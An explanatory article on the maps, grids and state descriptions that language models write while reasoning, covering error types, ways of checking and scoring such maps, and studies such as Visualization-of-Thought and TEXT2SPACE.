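# Unreliable maps and state descriptions that language models write while reasoning

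## What a self-made map is and how it can go wrong

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write out a picture of a situation while they reason about it. A model may draw a maze in keyboard characters, keep a table of rooms and exits in a text adventure, or restate a puzzle board after every move. It then reasons from what it has written. A *self-made map* is any layout, table or description of a situation that the model itself writes while working on a task. It often differs from the *true state*, which is the actual arrangement held by the dataset, puzzle engine or simulator.

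Suppose a model has to plan a route across a room of nine squares. It starts at the bottom left (A) and the exit is at the top right (E). The instructions put one wall in the centre square and another in the square to the right of it. The model draws the second wall above the centre instead:

```
true state      model's map
. . E           . # E
. # #           . # .
A . .           A . .
```

The model gives the route shown on its map, which is right, right, up, up. The third move hits a real wall that the map omits. The only route that works is up, up, right, right, which the map shows as blocked. The model's planning is fine, since every move follows from its map.

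### Why models write things down, and in what form

A language model chooses each new word, or part of a word, based on the prompt and everything it has written so far. This text therefore serves as working memory for later steps. Within a single answer, the model can also use its internal calculations over the earlier text. But an agent usually takes one action per call, sees the result and starts a new call, and often only text carries over between calls.

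The language model behind the game-playing agents in *State Design Matters* (Wong, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) keeps no internal state from one time step to the next, so the prompt has to contain everything the next decision needs: the game manual, the current observation, some account of the past and the list of legal actions. In one version, the account of the past is a summary of at most 25 tokens (word fragments), which the same model rewrites after every step. The agent sees this summary instead of the full history when it picks its next action, so if the summary is wrong, the agent has only the current observation to check it against.

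Once a model writes down a mistake, nothing distinguishes it from the facts it has written. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) offers some evidence that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, tend to stick with an early error. The experimenters took the first step of a model's reasoning, derived an answer from that step alone, and compared it with the answer the model reached after its full reasoning. When the first step was wrong, the final answer was likely to be wrong too. Problem difficulty may explain part of this link, since a hard problem makes errors more likely in both the first step and the final answer.

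Self-made maps come in a few usual forms. The character grid is the one drawn above. Here is the true state of the same room in three others:

```
JSON coordinates   {"agent": [0,0], "exit": [2,2], "walls": [[1,1],[2,1]]}
running notes      At the start. Centre blocked, also the square right of it.
list of facts      (bottom-left, up, middle-left), (middle-left, up, top-left) ...
```

JSON is a standard text format for structured data. The coordinates here count squares from the bottom-left corner, and each fact in the last line is a triple of place, action and resulting place. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a coordinate map in *Theory of Space*, where models explore simulated rooms and must write out at each step where each object is and which way it faces.

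How a map can go wrong depends partly on its form. A character grid needs a legend, whose symbols can clash. A coordinate list mostly avoids this problem, but the format still lets a model put two objects in one square. Running notes tend to be too vague. In one of the games that Wong and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, noted that it had no message yet and that a scientist, a ship and a robot were nearby. It left out how far away each one was, which it needed to know to choose a move.

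### Visualization-of-Thought

Prompting for these drawings goes back to Wu, Mao and colleagues (2024), who introduced Visualization-of-Thought in the Microsoft Research paper *Mind's Eye of LLMs*. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) had already studied how eight models handle environments described in text, in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, and one of their prompts asked for a text-based map.

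Visualization-of-Thought only adds one line to the prompt: "Visualize the state after each reasoning step." It modifies chain-of-thought prompting, in which a request such as "Let's think step by step" leads the model to write a series of reasoning steps, each depending on the question and the steps before it. With the added line, the model alternates between reasoning steps and drawings until it answers. It bases each drawing on the instruction, the question, and all the reasoning and drawings so far, and bases the next reasoning step on the same material plus the new drawing. Each drawing records the last step and becomes input to the next, so an error in a drawing can get into the reasoning.

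Wu and colleagues tested the drawing prompt on a November 2023 preview of GPT-4, a model long since superseded. Accuracy at choosing the piece that fits a gap in a partly filled rectangle rose from 54% with the ordinary step-by-step prompt to 64%, and success at planning a complete route through a grid rose from 9% to 15%. In a third task, GPT-4 read a description of nine landmarks on a three-by-three grid, followed a set of directions and named the landmark at the end. It scored 59% with the drawing prompt and 54% with the ordinary one, a difference too small to be conclusive with 200 test items, although an instruction *not* to visualise cut the score to 35.5%. The drawing prompt did not help when the landmarks lay on a ring of twelve positions, where GPT-4 could turn the directions into addition and subtraction. It scored 49.5% there, slightly below the ordinary prompt's 52.5%.

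GPT-4 quite often drew without being asked, but the wording of the prompt strongly affected when and how often it drew. Deleting the word "reasoning" from the instruction led GPT-4 to answer first and draw afterwards in many route-planning cases, so the drawing could no longer inform the answer. Asking for "ascii-art" (pictures made of keyboard characters) raised the share of responses with a drawing for every step in the landmark task from 20% to 98.5%.

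The drawings were wrong about three times in four, by the team's own count, and some of the errors carried into later steps. In one tiling puzzle, GPT-4 ruled out the correct L-shaped piece, wrongly claiming that it overlapped its neighbours. It noticed the mistake only after reaching a position with no solution, then tried the piece again and got the right answer.

By 2026 the prompt included more safeguards against mistakes. In their version, Wong and colleagues told their agents to draw a map of at most six squares by six, limited to what the current observation explicitly shows, with consistent symbols and a legend where one helps. The agents also had to list how the map changed during their reasoning. Even so, the smaller models tested often drew incomplete or wrong maps.

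### Four kinds of error

A *mislabelled object* exists in the true state but has the wrong name or type on the map. Wong and colleagues found such errors in Messenger, a grid game in which the agent must fetch a message and take it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. The game describes its characters with synonyms, so the agent has to work out which character each description refers to. One agent marked a ship as "neutral" when it was the goal, and treated other characters as enemies.

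A *symbol conflict* is the use of one symbol for two different things, within a map or across successive maps. In the landmark task, GPT-4 put all nine landmarks in the right squares, but its legend used C for both a conch and a confectionery store. This did no visible harm, because GPT-4 wrote each landmark's name beside its letter in the steps that followed. LLaVA-7B, a small open model that takes both images and text, did worse in Messenger. It drew grids of # signs, which it described as both walls and the "dangerous airplane", and it used E for both east and an object.

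Conflicts across successive maps are harder to see because each map may look sound by itself. They overlap with what *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026), a study of grid puzzles, calls representation drift, in which the model's way of representing the problem shifts over time and its reasoning becomes inconsistent. Drift is the broader notion, since a model that numbers rows from the top at first and from the bottom later has drifted without reusing any symbol.

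An *invented structure* is an object, wall, path or rule on the map that is not in the true state. Wong and colleagues used a version of Tower of Hanoi with three disks on three pegs. LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B, the smallest model they tested, drew a three-by-three table holding the numbers 0 to 8, as if there were nine disks. In the nine-square room at the start of this section, the wall above the centre is an invented structure. The map also leaves out a wall beside the centre, but this omission doesn't fall under any of the four headings, although it makes the map less accurate.

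A *state-tracking failure* is a stated situation that does not follow from the moves the model says it has made. Maniparambil and colleagues define it in nearly the same way, as a claimed board that differs from the combined effect of the model's stated actions. In another of the tiling puzzles, GPT-4 said it was placing a particular variant of the L-shaped piece and then drew a rectangle that did not match. This error is separate from poor play, since a model can make terrible moves and track them perfectly. It can also overlap with another error. If a model draws a bridge that it never placed, the bridge is an invented structure and the board is a state-tracking failure.

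### Accurate, consistent, used

A map is *accurate* if it matches the true state. It is *consistent* if it contradicts neither itself nor the record of what has happened so far. It is *used* if it affects the answer, meaning that a different map would have led the model to answer differently. These three properties are easily confused in discussions of model reasoning, and each requires a different test.

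A *truth check* measures the map's accuracy by comparing it with the true state. Two other checks test its consistency. An *internal check* uses only the map, its legend and the rules of the task, while a *record check* compares the map with what the model was told, observed and did. Checking the map can't show whether the model used it. To find out, an experimenter has to intervene, for instance by altering the map or replacing it with a correct one (a *supplied map*), and see whether the answer changes.

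GPT-4's map of nine landmarks was accurate but inconsistent, since the layout was right and the legend contradicted itself. In experiments by Momennejad and colleagues, models could evidently list a network's connections accurately but did not follow them when finding routes. The models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest, did well when asked which rooms or items connected to which. When they had to find a path using the same connections, in networks of tightly linked clusters, they went through links that did not exist, took needless detours or walked in loops. In thirty attempts at its least random setting, GPT-4 never found the shortest path to a place one cluster away.

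A map can be consistent with everything an agent has seen and still be wrong. For example, an agent that has seen three sides of a room might draw the fourth as solid wall when it actually has a door. If the agent's route lies elsewhere, the error doesn't affect the answer. A more harmful case comes from Maniparambil and colleagues, who planted mistakes in partly solved puzzles and had DeepSeek V3.2, an open reasoning model, continue from there. Some of the planted boards disagreed with the written list of moves, and the researchers think the model could partly recover by going back to that list. Other boards were internally consistent but broke a rule of the puzzle, for example by attaching too many bridges to an island. The model could find such an error only by deliberately checking the board against the rules, and the researchers conclude that it largely lacks the ability to do this.

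A model can also use a map that is neither accurate nor consistent. In BabyAI, a set of small grid-world tasks, Wong and colleagues saw weaker models write in their running summary that they had picked up an object when they had not, which contradicted the record of the game. Some agents acted on the false note and stopped before finishing the task. This evidence comes from game logs rather than a controlled test, but the link between the note and the early stop is fairly direct.

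Agreement between a map and an answer does not prove that the model used the map either, because the model may have derived both from the same description. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*, therefore score that agreement separately from correctness and call it "consistency", a narrower sense of the word than the one above. In one of their conditions, GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, read a description of a layout, answered a question about it and then drew the layout, so it could not have read the answer off the drawing. It answered 86.5% of the questions correctly, but its drawings reproduced only 50.6% of the relations in the descriptions.

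## How a map is checked and scored

Suppose a model guides a player through a room of four cells by four. The room holds the player, a box, a chest and one piece of wall, and the other 12 cells are empty. After its first move, the model draws this map:

```
true state      model's map     model's legend
. . # .         . . B .         P = player
C . . .         D . . .         B = box, wall
P B . .         P B . .         D = door
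. . . .         . . . O         O = pillar
```

The map has the player and the box in the right cells, but it marks the wall with the box's symbol, shows a door where the chest is, and adds a pillar in the bottom right corner, which is actually empty. Under the rules of the game, a room has exactly one player and one box, no two things share a cell, and doors are only at the edge of the room. The player can step only onto an empty cell or a door.

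### Running the three checks

A short program can run the internal check while the model is still working. It first checks the symbols and finds that B has two meanings. Then it counts the objects. The count would expose this error even if the legend listed B only as "box", because the map would then show two boxes in a room that can hold only one. Finally, it checks whether the map follows the rules. The false door is on the left edge, where doors are allowed, and the rules set no limit on pillars, so the check flags only the symbol conflict and misses the other two errors.

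Published internal checks can be much weaker than this. *MindCube* (2025), which tests how well models piece together a scene from a few photographs, counts a map as valid if it is well-formed JSON, its fields have the expected format and at least one object has a proper position. *Spatial Harness* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to maps that the open model Qwen3.5-27B built with the help of separate vision programs. Of these maps, 99.52% were valid, but they contained only 72% of the things they should have shown.

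For the record check, suppose the instructions put the player in the bottom left corner and a wall in the third cell of the top row. The model then moves the player up one cell, and the game reports a chest directly above the player and a box directly to the right.

The program first replays the model's stated move on the model's previous map and compares the result with the new map. One step up from the corner leads to the cell where the new map has the player, so the replay finds no error if nothing else has changed. It would find one if the pillar had only just appeared, because walking up one cell doesn't create a pillar. But it misses a pillar that was already on the previous map, since a replay from the model's own map tests only the latest update. A replay from the original instructions tests the whole chain of moves, but requires a record of every move and the rules for what each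 one does. Replay works in much the same way when a model writes its picture of a game as program code.

Next, the program compares the map with each observation. The box is where the game reported it. The check catches the mislabelled object above the player, where the game reported a chest but the map has a door. It accepts the wall, because the legend lets B mean "wall". It also accepts the pillar, because the player has not been near that corner. A stricter check would reject every mark that has no source in the record. This would catch the pillar but also reject well-reasoned guesses that happened to be right, so it suits tasks that forbid guesses on the map, such as those of Wong and colleagues.

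Checking a map takes more work if the record consists of photographs. Cao and colleagues suggest a possible extension of their system that would load the estimated layout into a physics engine, render the view from each camera position and compare it with the original photograph. A mismatch would help locate the error.

The truth check finds all three wrong cells, including the pillar. It requires a record of the true state, which is easy to get from a puzzle engine or a simulator but often impossible to get elsewhere. The scorer also has to decide how to match names, because a program that requires exact wording will count "trunk" in place of "chest" as an error.

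Even a truth check, which compares the map with the actual state, can miss errors. Suppose the model writes that it moved the player up twice when it moved only once, then draws the player in the correct cell. The drawing is accurate but doesn't follow from the stated moves, so only replaying those moves exposes the error. A truth check can also miss a symbol used for two things, such as the C that GPT-4 used twice on its map of nine landmarks.

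The checks therefore differ both in the material they need and in the errors that get past them:

| Check | Needs | Mislabelled object | Symbol conflict | Invented structure | State-tracking failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Map, legend, rules | Misses it unless the label breaks a rule | Catches it within one map | Misses it unless it breaks a rule | Misses it unless the result is illegal |
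| Record | Map, legend, instructions, observations, moves, earlier maps | Catches it if the record names the object | Catches a change of meaning between maps | Misses it if the model never saw the spot | Catches it by replay |
| Truth | Map, legend, true state | Catches it | Misses it if the scorer accepts either meaning | Catches it | Misses it if the map happens to be right |

### Why an internal check cannot show that a map is right

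An internal check can prove that a map is wrong without comparing it to the actual room. For example, if every room has exactly one box and the map shows two, the map must be wrong.

The check cannot prove that a map is right, because it uses only the map, the legend and the rules. Suppose two different rooms both obey the rules, and the model draws a correct map of the first. The map passes. If the model draws the same map when it is in the second room, the map is wrong, but it passes again because the check has the same information. This can happen whenever the rules allow more than one arrangement.

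The mirror image of the room is a good example:

```
true state      mirror image
. . # .         . # . .
C . . .         . . . C
P B . .         . . B P
. . . .         . . . .
```

Internal checks can't distinguish a map from its left-right mirror image unless the rules treat left and right differently. In both drawings, each symbol has one meaning, the object counts are the same, and the same objects are at an edge or next to each other.

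A record check detects the mirror image only if the record distinguishes left from right. Distances alone can't do this, because a reflection leaves them unchanged. If the game had reported only that the chest was one step above the player and the box one step to the side, both drawings would fit. But the game reported that the box is to the right, which rules out the mirror image. A photograph would also rule it out, as would a note that the box is on the player's right when the player faces the chest.

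*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) reports that one small model trained for spatial planning on a grid had almost identical internal states for positions on opposite sides of the grid's central axis. This is weak evidence that models can confuse mirrored positions, but it doesn't show that they write mirrored maps, because the finding is about internal states.

Turning a map into a working simulation does not remove the limit either. The physics engine that Cao and colleagues use calculates distances and views from a layout that their system has estimated, so the results agree with one another but can all be wrong if the layout is wrong. The researchers note that running the simulation enforces consistency with the layout, while accuracy still depends on the estimates.

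Finished puzzles are an exception because they have no hidden arrangement to match. Any grid that satisfies every rule and clue is correct, even if the puzzle has several solutions. Maniparambil and colleagues mark the puzzles in their benchmark with programs that rebuild the model's final grid and test it against all of these constraints. The grid passes or fails, with no partial credit. The same test would not validate a half-finished board that the model writes along the way, because that board must match the actual result of the moves so far.

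### Counting cells and objects

Comparing models requires a score as well as a list of faults. The simplest score is the share of cells that the map gets right. The model's map of the room gets 13 of 16, or 81%, which is only slightly better than a blank map, which gets 12 of 16, or 75%, because 12 of the cells are empty. The gap is smaller in a larger room. With the same four things in a room of ten cells by ten, a blank map scores 96%, and a map with the model's three errors scores 97%.

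Counting only the things on the map removes this advantage. Two of the five things marked on the map are correct, so its *precision* is 40%. Two of the four things in the room are marked correctly, so its *recall* is 50%. An invented object lowers precision, and an omitted object lowers recall. Mislabelling the chest as a door lowers both, because it adds a false door and omits the chest. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here is 2 × 0.40 × 0.50 / (0.40 + 0.50) = 0.44.

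These figures depend on how the scorer reads the map. If the scorer accepts B as "wall" in the top row, precision is 60% and recall is 75%. If the scorer ignores the labels and checks only which cells hold something, precision is 80% and recall is 100%. Comparing these last two figures with the original ones shows that the map has every real thing in the right place and that most of its errors are in the labels, although the pillar is wrong on every reading.

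F1 can hide large differences between models. Sapunov (2026), in *Theory of Code Space*, had coding agents explore generated software projects of 27 to 30 modules and write out which modules depend on which. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models from early 2026, had almost the same F1, at 0.68 and 0.66. About 98% of the dependencies Claude listed were real, but it found only half of those that existed. GPT-5.3-Codex found 60% of the real dependencies, but 22% of the ones it listed were wrong. For modules that a program loads according to a settings file, GPT-5.3-Codex found all the real dependencies, but two-thirds of the ones it listed were wrong. The results are preliminary, with one run per model on each of three projects.

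Some of the dependencies marked wrong were not invented. Sapunov's scorer requires exact file names, so a model gets no credit for naming the folder instead of the file inside it, or for adding a component's name to the correct file name. Measuring recall against the true state also penalizes a model for what it never saw. The agents had only 20 actions, and these two opened about half of the files, so some of the missing dependencies were probably in files they had never read.

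### Shifted maps and relation scores

Cell and object scores both break down when a map is correct apart from its position on the grid. Here is a perfect drawing of the room, shifted one column to the right:

```
true state      shifted map
. . # .         . . . #
C . . .         . C . .
P B . .         . P B .
. . . .         . . . .
```

The shifted map gets 9 of 16 cells right, or 56%, which is well below the blank map's score. Its precision and recall are both zero. Yet all six pairs of objects keep their relative directions. For example, the box is still to the right of the player, and the chest is still above the player. A scorer can account for the shift by aligning the maps first or by scoring the relations between objects instead of their positions.

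*MindCube* combines the two methods. The prompt leaves the orientation of the map open, so the scorer tries a fixed set of rotations and keeps the best match. The set contains quarter turns but no reflections, so a mirrored map still loses points. This alignment is fair for questions about how the parts of a scene relate to one another. It would be too lenient for an agent that plans its moves on the map, because with a map turned by 90 degrees, the agent would move sideways when it should move up.

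The scorer then compares directions between pairs of objects. It counts one object as left or right of another if the horizontal distance is greater than the vertical, and otherwise as above or below. Objects in nearly the same spot get special categories. *Coverage* is the share of real objects that appear on the map. *Directional similarity* is the share of true relations that the map preserves, counting only objects that appear both on the map and in the true state.

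If the scorer ignores the second B, only the player and the box on the model's map of the room meet this condition, so coverage is 50%. Directional similarity is 100%, because the only pair left to compare is correct. It would be 17% if the scorer counted all six pairs in the room.

Under these definitions, a model can add any number of invented objects to its map without lowering its scores. The pillar does not exist in the room, so it enters neither score. *MindCube* also has a strict test, which a map passes only if all the relations between the real objects match under one of the rotations. This test ignores invented objects too. The overall similarity score gives direction a weight of 0.7 and the way objects face a weight of 0.3. It leaves out coverage, so missing objects do not necessarily lower it.

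A model's maps can have a high overall score even when many of them fail the strict test. After Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model from 2025, was trained to draw maps, its maps were on average 78% similar to the correct ones, but only 46% passed the strict test. The pass rate rose to 89% when the correct maps listed objects in a fixed spatial order. The researchers think the model could take advantage of this predictable order without understanding the scene any better, so they used a random order for their main results.

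Relation scores also depend on how finely the scorer divides directions. The mirror image of the room keeps four of the six relations under the four-way division in *MindCube*, which treats a diagonal as up or down. It keeps only one under the eight compass directions that Zhang and colleagues use to describe layouts. That relation is between the player and the chest directly above.

Huang and colleagues turn a record check into a score by measuring what share of the relations in the description the model has read are shown in the drawing. A program generates the descriptions from the true layout, so a drawing that contradicts the description also contradicts the layout. But the score covers only what the description mentions, so an extra object in the drawing does not lower it as long as the described relations remain correct.

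### Scoring positions by distance

Directions alone do not show how far off an object is. Zhang and colleagues therefore score positions with this formula:

```
positional score = (K/N) × e^(−RMSE/L)
```

N is the number of objects in the scene, and K is the number the model has placed. RMSE, the root mean squared error, measures how far the objects on the map are from their true positions. It squares the distances before averaging them, so large errors count more. L is the root mean square of the objects' distances from the origin of the map, where the agent started. Dividing by L makes an error of one metre count less in a large scene than in a small one.

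Suppose a model places 10 of 12 objects with an RMSE of a quarter of L. Its score is (10/12) × e^(−0.25), or about 0.83 × 0.78, which is 0.65.

Because coordinates are measured from the starting point, some shifted maps lose no marks. In the four-by-four room, the player started in the bottom left corner. If the model shifts everything one column to the right, including the starting point, the relative coordinates stay the same and the map gets full marks. If it has the starting point right but places the box, chest and wall one column too far to the right, the directions between those three objects are still correct, but none of them is in the right cell. The RMSE is then one cell and, since L is about 2.5 cells, the score is 0.67.

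Under this formula, a model can sometimes score higher by leaving an object off its map. Suppose it has placed 11 of 12 objects exactly and can only roughly estimate the last one's position. If it leaves that object out, it scores 11/12, or about 0.92. If it places the object at a distance d from the true position, it scores e^(−d/(L√12)), which is lower than 0.92 once d exceeds about 0.3L.

Zhang and colleagues define K as the number of predicted objects. This leaves it unclear how invented objects are scored, but neither possible reading penalises them. If K includes every predicted object, an invented one could raise the score. A model that placed all 12 objects perfectly and invented three more would have a K/N of 15/12, or 1.25, and there would be no true positions from which to measure the errors of the extra three. If K includes only objects that exist, invented objects don't affect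 the score.

This gap may matter little in the rooms tested, because the agent learns the names of all the objects before it starts exploring and has no obvious reason to add others. An agent exploring an unfamiliar building would have no such list. The final correctness score would not necessarily make up for the gap, because it is the plain average of the positional score, the accuracy of the directions between pairs of objects and the share of objects that face the right way.

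### Scoring by consequences

How much an error matters depends on what the map is for. In *Video2Layout* (2025), a study of layouts reconstructed from video, scores on minimum-distance questions rose from 25.1% to 38.3% as the maps became more precise. Scores on direction questions started high, improved moderately and then levelled off.

A score can take this into account by comparing what the map allows with what the true state allows. From the player's cell in the four-by-four room, the only legal move is down, because the chest and the box block the way up and right. On the model's map, the player can also go up through the false door. Half of the moves the map allows are legal, so its precision is 50%. Its recall is 100% because it allows every legal move.

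Both figures are lower for longer sequences of moves. When the player chooses at random among the moves the map allows, a four-move sequence has a 38% chance of being legal in the room. When the player chooses at random among the moves the room allows, the sequence has a 92% chance of being legal on the map. On the fourth move, one in twelve of these sequences reaches the bottom right corner, where the map has a pillar. Drawing the wall as a box makes no difference for any number of moves, since both block the player.

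In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) developed a score of this kind for chess. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) had already proposed chess as a test of whether language models keep track of a situation. Chess suits this because a program can work out the exact board after any list of moves.

Scoring a chess position by the percentage of correct squares can hide a serious error. A position that is correct except for a missing king has 63 of 64 squares right, more than 98%, but makes no sense as chess. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) requires an exact match of the complete board after every move. This would catch the missing king, but it gives a board with one misplaced pawn the same failing score as a board full of nonsense.

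To measure precision, Harang and colleagues generate random sequences of legal moves from the stated position and calculate the share that are also legal from the true position. To measure recall, they generate the sequences from the true position and test them on the stated one. Longer sequences make the test harsher. If 90% of the legal moves at each step are also legal in the other position, a whole sequence of four moves has a 66% chance of being legal (0.9^4), and a sequence of twenty has a 12% chance (0.9^20).

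Nearly all long sequences fail, so reliably estimating their success rate by testing them directly takes a great many samples. The researchers instead estimate the share of moves that remain legal at each step and multiply these shares together. In a simplified case where the share is the same at every step, the number of samples needed grows with the square of the sequence length instead of exponentially.

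In one test of the score, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, read the moves of 10,000 real games, cut off at between 5 and 50 moves, and wrote out the resulting positions in standard chess notation. With sequences of four moves, its average precision fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to about 0.015 for the longest. Random boards scored about 0.0008 in a comparison after five moves, so GPT-4o had kept track of a good deal in the short games.

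The researchers also compared precision with edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the stated position into the correct one. Across all the games, the two scores ranked the positions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.69 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation weakened as the games got longer, until the scores were almost unrelated. Edit distance may therefore be a reasonable substitute for precision when a model's board is nearly right, but not when it is badly wrong.

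The method needs the true state and a program that can apply the rules, which limits it to fairly formal settings. Its results also depend on how many moves ahead it checks and, as Harang and colleagues acknowledge, on how the prompt asks for the position. It can also miss an error that does not change which moves are legal. For example, a map that swaps two harmless objects might get a perfect score and still lead the model to fetch the wrong one.

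## Drawing tests with a known layout, and training on them

The simplest way to check whether a model draws accurately is to have it draw a known layout. Wu and colleagues did this with GPT-4 in 2024, in their grid-navigation and tiling tasks. They checked whether the last drawing in each response met the task's requirements, such as avoiding obstacles and not overlapping pieces, and whether it matched the actual state at that point.

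About 51% of the grid drawings and 52% of the tiling drawings obeyed the requirements, but 26% and 24% matched the true state. If every accurate drawing also obeyed the requirements, roughly half of the drawings that obeyed the requirements did not match the true state.

When its drawing was accurate, GPT-4 answered correctly in 65% of the grid cases and 77% of the tiling cases. The tiling figure is less impressive given that guessing would score about 50%, since each question offered two versions of a piece, and that GPT-4 scored 64% across all the tiling questions, including those with inaccurate drawings. Accurate drawings are probably also more common in easy puzzles, which would raise the figure even if GPT-4 did not use its drawings. In one case it drew the board correctly, with a straight gap of four squares, but chose the wrong version of the straight piece to fill it.

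Scoring these drawings took some interpretation, because GPT-4 used nearly 30 symbols to track its progress through the grids. It sometimes marked its path with arrows or numbers, and sometimes turned road squares it had already crossed into obstacles so that it wouldn't go back. Under a literal check, those obstacles would count as invented structures, although they were useful notes.

### Drawing is harder than reading

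In April 2026, Huang and colleagues removed much of this ambiguity with TEXT2SPACE, a set of 20,000 layouts in fixed drawing formats. A program builds each layout from lettered objects. It starts with one object and relates each new one to an existing object by one of eight directions (above, below, left, right and the four diagonals). It rejects any relation that contradicts the earlier ones, then adds more until the layout is as complex as required. The layouts have two to eight objects and up to twelve relations.

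The program then turns the relations into sentences with varied wording, so one object may be described as left of another, to the west of it or at its 9 o'clock. Finally, it picks a question that has only one possible answer. In slightly more than half of the test items, the description states the answer directly, and in the rest the model has to infer it.

In one example, the description places B diagonally below A on the right, D directly to the right of B, and C both below B and to the lower right of A. Without its borders, the correct drawing looks like this:

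```
A . .
. B D
. C .
```

The question is where C lies horizontally relative to D. No sentence mentions C and D together. But C is in the same column as B, and D is to the right of B, so C is to the left of D.

Six models from 2024 and 2025 completed 1,000 test items. In one task they drew a layout from its description, and in another they described a layout from its drawing. The drawing score is the share of described relations that the drawing shows, and the reading score is the share of the model's own description that is true of the drawing. The last three columns show how often each model answered the question correctly from different material. All figures are percentages.

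| Model | Drawing | Reading | Answers from text alone | Answers after drawing its own map | Answers from text and a supplied map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.1 | 38.4 | 42.0 | 36.7 | 55.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.9 | 57.4 | 71.7 | 66.9 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.2 | 55.8 | 75.0 | 66.6 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.0 | 59.7 | 84.8 | 82.3 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.6 | 72.5 | 85.8 | 83.8 | 92.8 |
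| GPT-OSS-20B | 44.0 | 58.1 | 93.3 | 91.9 | 97.0 |

Every model scored higher at reading grids than at drawing them, by 13 to 27 percentage points. Huang and colleagues explain the gap by noting that a model can read a relation off a grid by looking at only two objects at a time, but to draw the grid it has to place all the objects so that every relation holds at once.

That explanation is plausible, but the two scores are not equally strict. A model that describes a drawing can mention only the obvious relations, while a model that draws has to satisfy every relation in the description. It is also unclear how strict the drawing score is. The definition gives partial credit, yet the researchers write that GPT-OSS-20B failed to draw an accurate layout in 56% of cases. If the figures count whole layouts, a single misplaced letter makes a drawing count as a failure, and a typical drawing is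 better than the score suggests.

The instructions may have caused some of the errors too. They require the model to place diagonal neighbours exactly one cell apart, but the example above breaks this rule because C is two rows below A. A model that followed the rule literally would put C in the same square as B. The prompts included five worked examples, which probably reduced these errors.

### Replacing the model's map with a correct one

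The most informative test is in the last three columns of the table. GPT-4.1 answered 85.8% of the questions correctly from the text alone, 83.8% when it drew its own map first, and 92.8% when it was given a map along with the text.

To answer a question using a map, a model must construct the map from the description and then read the answer off it. Supplying a correct map leaves only the second step to the model. GPT-4.1 scored nine points higher with the supplied map than with its own, which would be unlikely if it read maps badly, so the fault lies mainly in construction. It also scored 90.1% when it saw the correct map without the description, so it could read most of these maps.

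The prompts for these conditions differ in ways that could affect the result. When a map is supplied, the model is instructed to trust the map if it conflicts with the text. When the model draws its own map, it has to give both the drawing and the answer in one response.

A second version of the experiment removes most of these differences. The model receives the same instructions in both conditions, to draw in one turn and answer in the next. In one condition, the experimenters replace its drawing with the correct one before asking the question. GPT-4.1 scored 81.0% with its own drawing and 93.0% with the replacement. All six models scored higher with the replacement, by 7 to 13 points.

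A correct map also leaves less to infer, because the grid already shows where C is relative to D. The test therefore shows which step fails, but not that the models would reason well about space if they could draw. People benefit from the same help. Eleven volunteers averaged 87% from descriptions alone and 98% from descriptions with drawings.

Drawing its own layout hurt a model's accuracy much less than being given a correct drawing helped. GPT-4.1's two-point drop could be chance with 1,000 questions, although all six models did worse when they drew first in a single response. GPT-4.1's answers were also correct far more often than its drawings, so it probably still relied on the description for many of its answers.

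### Maps of rooms seen in panoramas

A model that maps a room from an image has to work out for itself which objects exist and how they relate, information that a written description would give it. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Ready for Omnidirectional Spatial Reasoning?* (May 2025) tested eight models on this task with 360-degree images of simulated rooms. For each image, the models received a list of object categories and had to give the position of every object in those categories on a ten-by-ten grid, as seen from above.

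The scorer pairs objects on the map with real objects of the same category to minimize the total distance between them. A pair counts as a match if the two positions are within two squares of each other. As in *MindCube*, the scorer keeps the best-scoring rotation of the map. Even so, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest F1 at 0.27, followed by GPT-4o at 0.26. Both models date from 2024.

Some models often returned output that the scorer could not use. Gemini 1.5 Pro returned a properly formatted map 99.5% of the time and GPT-4o 97.5%, compared with 79% for Llama-3.2-90B, 45% for DeepSeek-VL2, 11% for LLaVA-v1.5-13B and 4% for Janus-Pro-7B. For the last few models, a low map score is therefore weak evidence that they misunderstood the room.

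The researchers also measured how often absent objects got onto the maps. They expanded the list in the prompt with ten object categories that were not in the room. Five were the most common categories in the dataset, and the other five often appear alongside objects that were in the room. All eight models reported at least one absent object in most rooms, from 77% of rooms for Qwen2.5-VL-72B to 88% for LLaVA-v1.5-13B. About 18% of the objects that GPT-4o reported and 37% of those that DeepSeek-VL2 reported did not exist.

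These objects are invented structures, but the prompt encouraged them. It introduced the list as the categories "to care about in this scene", which implies that the room contains them. The rates therefore show how often models add objects to a map when a prompt falsely suggests them. They would probably be lower if the models had to name the objects without a list.

The models next answered questions about the rooms, either directly or after drawing a map. This time, the list contained only objects that were in the rooms. For one type of question, the model had to imagine standing beside one object and facing a second, then choose which of eight directions a third was in. Seven of the eight models did better without their maps. GPT-4o, for example, scored 28.5% without a map and 21.6% with one. The exception was Llama-3.2-90B, which improved from 12.3% to 19.6% with a map.

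The researchers suggest that inaccurate maps interfered with what the models could otherwise infer from the image. This explanation fits the TEXT2SPACE results, but the evidence for it here is weaker. Random guessing among eight directions would score 12.5%, and three of the models scored below that with their maps. DeepSeek-VL2 barely changed, from 13.1% to 12.9%. The test also had no condition with a supplied map, so it is hard to tell whether bad maps lowered the scores or the models could not use a map to answer this kind of question.

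Maps helped all eight models with counting. GPT-4o's score, for example, rose from 64.5% to 69.6%. A count depends only on the number of entries on the map, so putting an object in the wrong square doesn't change the count. The request for a map also listed the kinds of object in the room, which may have helped too. On questions about which object was closest, five models did better after drawing a map and three did worse.

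### Right objects in the wrong places

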